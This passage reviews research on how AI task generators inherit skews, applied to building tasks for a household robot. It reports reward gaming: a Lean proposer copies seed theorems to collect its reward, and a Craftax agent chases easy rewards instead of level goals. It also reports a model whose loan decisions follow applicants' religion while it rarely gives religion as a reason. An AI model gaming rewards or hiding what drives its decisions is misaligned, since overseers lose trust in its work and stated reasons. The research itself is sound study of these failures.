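An auditor who starts with a list of preferences can only confirm or reject those. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built a program that makes its own list of suspected preferences. They tested it on seven models making yes-or-no decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions.

The program groups the applications by similarity into ten clusters, takes three from each, and prompts a language model to suggest features that might affect a decision. The program doesn't give this model the decisions, so the model can't just describe a pattern in them. For each suggested feature, the program writes two versions of an application, one that strengthens the feature and one that removes it. It discards features whose edits also change something else, then tests whether the decision flips more often in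 one direction than in the other.

Arcuschin and colleagues' program rediscovered effects of gender and race that earlier researchers had found by hand, and it found new ones, including effects of Spanish fluency and formal writing. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, but it rarely gave religion as a reason. The program was meant to find such unstated influences, so it drops any feature that a model cites in more than 30% of the relevant cases. An audit of task preferences should keep those features, because a stated preference skews the tasks just as much as a hidden one.

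The method fits one part of the task loop very well, namely the interestingness filter, since it also makes yes-or-no decisions. The engineer could give the program a few thousand household tasks and let it suggest features such as "involves another person", "repeats one step many times" or "has a visible result". It would then write each task both ways and record which versions the filter accepts. For example, the filter might see 1,000 pairs of tasks that differ only in whether another person is present. Suppose that in 60 pairs it accepts only the solo version, and in 30 only the version with a person. McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues use, ignores the pairs with matching decisions and computes

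(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10

A result this large would occur by chance about 0.16% of the time. Because the program tests 40 features at once, some will look important by luck, so it divides the usual 5% threshold by 40. The result narrowly misses the new threshold of 0.125%, and the engineer would need more pairs before blaming the filter.

The proposal step is harder to test this way because it has no yes-or-no answer. One option is to mix people's proposals with the generator's, have the program suggest features that might distinguish them, and count those features in a fresh batch from each source. The mix has to include people's proposals because the program bases its suggestions on the tasks it reads. If none of them mentions a toddler, it will probably never suggest checking for toddlers.

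Arcuschin and colleagues' program doesn't remove the blind spot, since a language model still suggests the features. Its results also depend on wording. In the hiring task, it tested gender in several ways, such as changing pronouns or first names, and a model could show a significant effect in one version and none in another. A feature with no significant effect in one test may therefore still matter. The engineer should also have the program test features suggested by people, including the families who kept notes on their chores.

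## How far prompts, examples and feedback change the proposals

Developers can try to correct a skew in the proposed tasks with examples, instructions and feedback, and how hard this is indicates the strength of the generator's prior. A few examples should be enough to change the proposals if the prior is weak, but a strong prior should still be visible after all three. Researchers have tested these methods on different models and kinds of output, so the sizes of the effects aren't directly comparable.

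### Skewed examples

Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, measured how examples in the prompt change the tables a model generates, such as invented census records listing age, race, sex and income. They tested four open models, the largest with 70 billion weights.

The models first wrote records without examples, which gave a baseline close to the prior. The researchers then put some of these records back into the prompt as examples, because the presence and format of examples can shift the output even when their content is neutral. Finally, they changed one attribute, such as race, in a chosen share of the examples and counted how often the changed value appeared in 5,000 new records.

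In all four models, the share of Black people in the new records rose roughly in a straight line with their share in the examples. The line also became steeper as the number of examples grew from 20 to 80. Recasens and colleagues describe the output as a mixture, which in simplified form is

output ≈ (1 − α) · prior + α · examples

where α is between 0 and 1 and grows with the number of examples. They use this as a way of thinking about the results and did not estimate α.

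Suppose the household robot's generator proposes cooperation tasks 2% of the time by default, and α is 0.6. If half of the engineer's examples involve people, about 31% of the proposals will too. To get the 20% she wants, about a third of her examples should involve people.

The same formula suggests that the effect of good starting examples may fade. Suppose 20% of her first examples involve people, but each later batch is prompted only with examples from the batch before it. The share involving people then falls to 12.8%, 8.5% and 5.9% in the first three batches, and keeps falling toward the prior's 2%. If half of the examples always came from her original set, the share would settle at about 10%.

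The models still behaved differently when given 80 examples. One dataset covered whether people with criminal records reoffend. With unaltered real records as examples, three models produced a gap of 0.13 to 0.19 between the share of African-American people labelled as reoffending and the share of everyone else. Qwen-70B produced a gap of 0.51, which the researchers attribute to bias the model already had.

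Instructions had less predictable effects than examples. With 30% of the examples manipulated, telling Qwen-70B to balance the labels across groups cut its gap on this dataset from 0.72 to 0.06. But the records also became much less useful, since a classifier trained on them scored 0.39 instead of 0.56 (where 1 is perfect). The same kind of instruction left Mixtral's gap on the census records unchanged at 0.27.

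Much of this probably carries over to task generators, because they also imitate the examples in their prompts. The main difference is that a table has fixed columns, so the models only had to change how often a word appeared, while a new task needs new content. A generator given ten toddler tasks might propose many more, all about the same toddler at the same stair gate. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with task descriptions and measuring the share of toddler tasks and how much they differ from one another.

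### A fixed target

Feedback about the agent can be more useful than examples, because it shows the generator what the agent still can't do. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) used such feedback to train a small neural network to play Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters on increasingly dangerous floors. The generator, Qwen3-235B, writes new levels of the game as Python code.

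The archive starts with four hand-written levels, which cover collecting coal, killing a zombie, making a pickaxe, and eating, drinking and sleeping. Each cycle then has five steps:

1. A program selects a parent level. The agent must succeed at it at least half the time, and must succeed less than a quarter of the time at any levels already derived from it. Among these candidates, the program favours high learnability, defined as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate.
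2. Qwen reads a description of the parent and the agent's success rates on the parent and the full game, then describes a new level in words.
3. In a second call, Qwen turns the description into code, with similar earlier levels as examples. The code can change the map, the starting equipment, some of the rules and the goal.
4. The agent briefly plays the level, and the program discards it if the code fails.
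5. The agent trains on new levels, archived levels and the full game. The full game always gets 20% of the simulated steps, which keeps training tied to the target and supplies the success rates for step 2.

In one early level, for example, Qwen gave the agent ready-made workstations and extra resources to help it make iron armour. Once the agent could do this reliably, the next level removed the help and required more of the agent.

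The feedback was useful only if the agent tried to reach each level's goal. Craftax gives frequent rewards for easy things such as eating, and the agent tended to collect these instead. Qwen then couldn't distinguish levels that were too hard from levels whose goals the agent was ignoring. Mitsides and colleagues therefore added a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's recent average score on the full game.

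After two billion steps, the agent's mean return (average total reward per game) was 48.55, 17% higher than the best comparison method's 41.59. It killed gnome warriors in 15% of test games and gnome archers in 11%, while every comparison method scored 0% on both. The method took about 32 hours, against 9 for ordinary training on the same hardware, so the comparison doesn't show what ordinary training could achieve with equal time.

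The researchers also removed or weakened one part at a time:

| Version | Mean return |
|---|---|
| Full method | 48.55 |
| Parent levels chosen at random | 46.44 |
| Generator with 80 billion weights | 45.88 |
| Generator with 30 billion weights | 44.38 |
| Generator chooses only the goal | 42.82 |
| Ordinary training, no generated levels | 41.59 |
| Generator gets no information about the parent level or the agent | 41.12 |

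The version in the last row is closest to the generator's defaults, although its prompt still described the game. Training on its levels was no more useful than ordinary training. This is good evidence that the generator needed information about the agent or the parent level, but the experiment removed both at once, so it can't separate their effects. It is weaker evidence about the prior, because Mitsides and colleagues compared scores, not the mix of levels each version proposed.

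Choosing parents at random lowered the mean return only slightly, but success against gnome warriors fell from 15% to 0.6%.

Feedback could change the proposals only within limits that the developers had set. Every goal combines achievements that Craftax already records, such as collecting coal or defeating a zombie, so the generator never had to write a new kind of checker. For a household robot, the equivalent of the game would be a simulated home. If that home contained no toddler, developers couldn't tell from the robot's success rates that it can't wait for one.

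### Rewarding the proposer

Another option is to retrain the generator. *Absolute Zero* does this by rewarding the proposer for difficult tasks that the solver sometimes gets right. But the proposer gets the same reward for two equally difficult tasks, even if the solver would learn much more from one of them. *CompassPlay* (2026) instead rewards the proposer for tasks that are likely to help the solver with a set of reference problems.

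The method uses gradients, which show how a model's error on a problem would change if its weights changed slightly. It calculates one gradient, g, from a correct solution to the proposed task and another, g_ref, from correct solutions to the reference problems. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

reward = (g · g_ref) / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖)

The reward is positive when a small training step on the task should also reduce the error on the reference problems, and negative when it should increase that error. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients prevents the proposer from getting a higher reward just by writing tasks with large gradients.

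In the coding experiment, one model with 7 billion parameters was both proposer and solver. The reference was 32 maths problems that never appeared in the proposer's prompt, and the solver practised only on code.

| Method | Coding accuracy | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| No reward for the proposer (one run) | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| *Absolute Zero*'s reward (three runs) | 56.9% | 47.7% |
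| *CompassPlay*'s reward (three runs) | 58.4% | 50.4% |

The new reward improved coding by 1.5 percentage points and maths by 2.65 over *Absolute Zero*'s reward. The maths gain is less certain, because it is only about one and a half times its standard error. Calculating the gradients also takes time, and when both methods had used about 69 hours of processor time, the new reward led by only about 1 point in coding and 0.7 in maths.

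The run without a proposer reward did as well in maths as *Absolute Zero*, so rewarding difficulty may not have made the proposed tasks better practice for maths. The unrewarded proposer still changed as the solver learned, because the two shared weights. The experiment also doesn't compare the kinds of task that each proposer wrote.

### The proposer that copied its examples

A second experiment shows how much a reward can change a proposer's output. The solver had to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. The proposer saw a seed theorem that the solver had already proved, then wrote a new one for it to prove. The proposer's reward was the similarity between the gradients for the new theorem's proofs and the gradient for the seed theorem's proof.

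The easiest way to earn this reward is to repeat the seed. At iteration 39, 77.5% of the proposer's theorems were identical to the seed except for names and spacing. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible proposals shared more than 80% of their tokens with their seed. With the ordinary difficulty reward, that proportion fell below 1% by iteration 40.

The researchers reduced the copying by multiplying the reward by 1 − J, where J is the fraction of the two theorems' distinct tokens that appear in both. If the theorems share 18 of their 22 distinct tokens, J is about 0.82 and the proposer receives about 18% of the reward. After this change, copying stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 to 150.

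The solver then proved 2,031 of 3,323 target theorems by iteration 150, compared with 2,010 under the difficulty reward. It matched the difficulty reward's final result with 40% fewer processor hours, but each method was run only once. Rewarding novelty alone did slightly worse than rewarding difficulty.

Token overlap is a crude measure of novelty. "Wipe the worktop" and "clean the kitchen counter" share only one of their six distinct words, so J is about 0.17 and a generator of household tasks would keep about 83% of the reward for rewording the same chore. The fix is probably safer in Lean, where the wording is much more constrained, but even there low overlap doesn't show that two theorems need different ideas to prove.

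### What happens if the proposer isn't rewarded

Retraining a proposer might also narrow what it writes. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tested this in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, using *Absolute Zero*'s method on a model with 3 billion weights. They compared ordinary training with a *frozen proposer* version, in which the model received no updates for its work as proposer. They tracked the model's entropy, a measure of how uncertain it is about each next token.

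Entropy fell during training in both versions but stayed higher with the frozen proposer. Chae and colleagues think this is because ordinary training updates the model for both roles, which narrows its output faster.

Higher entropy doesn't necessarily mean more varied tasks. A proposer could have high entropy over whether to name a variable "n" or "count" and still always write sorting exercises. The "frozen" proposer's weights still changed as it learned to solve problems, so the experiment doesn't preserve the original prior.

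Chae and colleagues also tried rewarding the proposer most for tasks that the solver gets right half the time. This had little effect on entropy and lowered validation accuracy by 2%.

### Lists of tasks and imagined users

A simpler way to correct a skew is to tell the generator which kind of task to write each time. A *taxonomy* is a list of such kinds, and a program can draw from it at random, as Ivison and colleagues' sampler does. The share of a particular task t is then

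share(t) = Σ w(c) · p(t | c)

where w(c) is how often the program draws category c, and p(t | c) is how often the generator writes t when asked for that category. The developer controls w, but p(t | c) still depends on the prior. Suppose the engineer gives "helping people" a fifth of the tasks. The generator could fill that fifth with fetching glasses of water and never mention waiting for a toddler.

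A more detailed taxonomy leaves fewer choices to the generator. *CLI-Universe* (Hua, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes each terminal task by its domain, the technical skill it needs, the kind of reasoning it should require and the type of engineering work. People chose the 17 domains, which include personal assistance and games as well as programming. The researchers derived the lists of skills, reasoning and engineering work from patterns in benchmark tasks, so these lists could have the same gaps as those tasks.

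Even a good list of domains doesn't determine which tasks survive or what the agent learns. In Hua and colleagues' system, a language model's ideas are scored for creativity and feasibility before development, and only 33.6% of candidates make it through the whole process. A domain whose tasks fail more often will end up with a smaller share than the list gave it. After training, the agent with 32 billion weights showed no gain in the benchmark's video-processing and games categories, although both were on the list.

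A language model wrote the list for several of the terminal datasets described earlier. If that model and the generator share a blind spot, drawing evenly from the list won't correct it.

A *persona* is a short description of an imagined user, such as a retired man with arthritis who lives alone. It could lead the generator to propose tasks it would otherwise miss, such as opening jars. But the generator still has to guess what this man wants help with, based on what people have written about men like him. A list of his actual chores would leave less to guess. In the living-room study, personal profiles barely changed GPT-4o's proposals.

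The families' notes could supply both the categories and the personas for the household robot. The notes would still leave out chores that people do without noticing, so the engineer should also spend a day in a few of the homes and write down what she sees.
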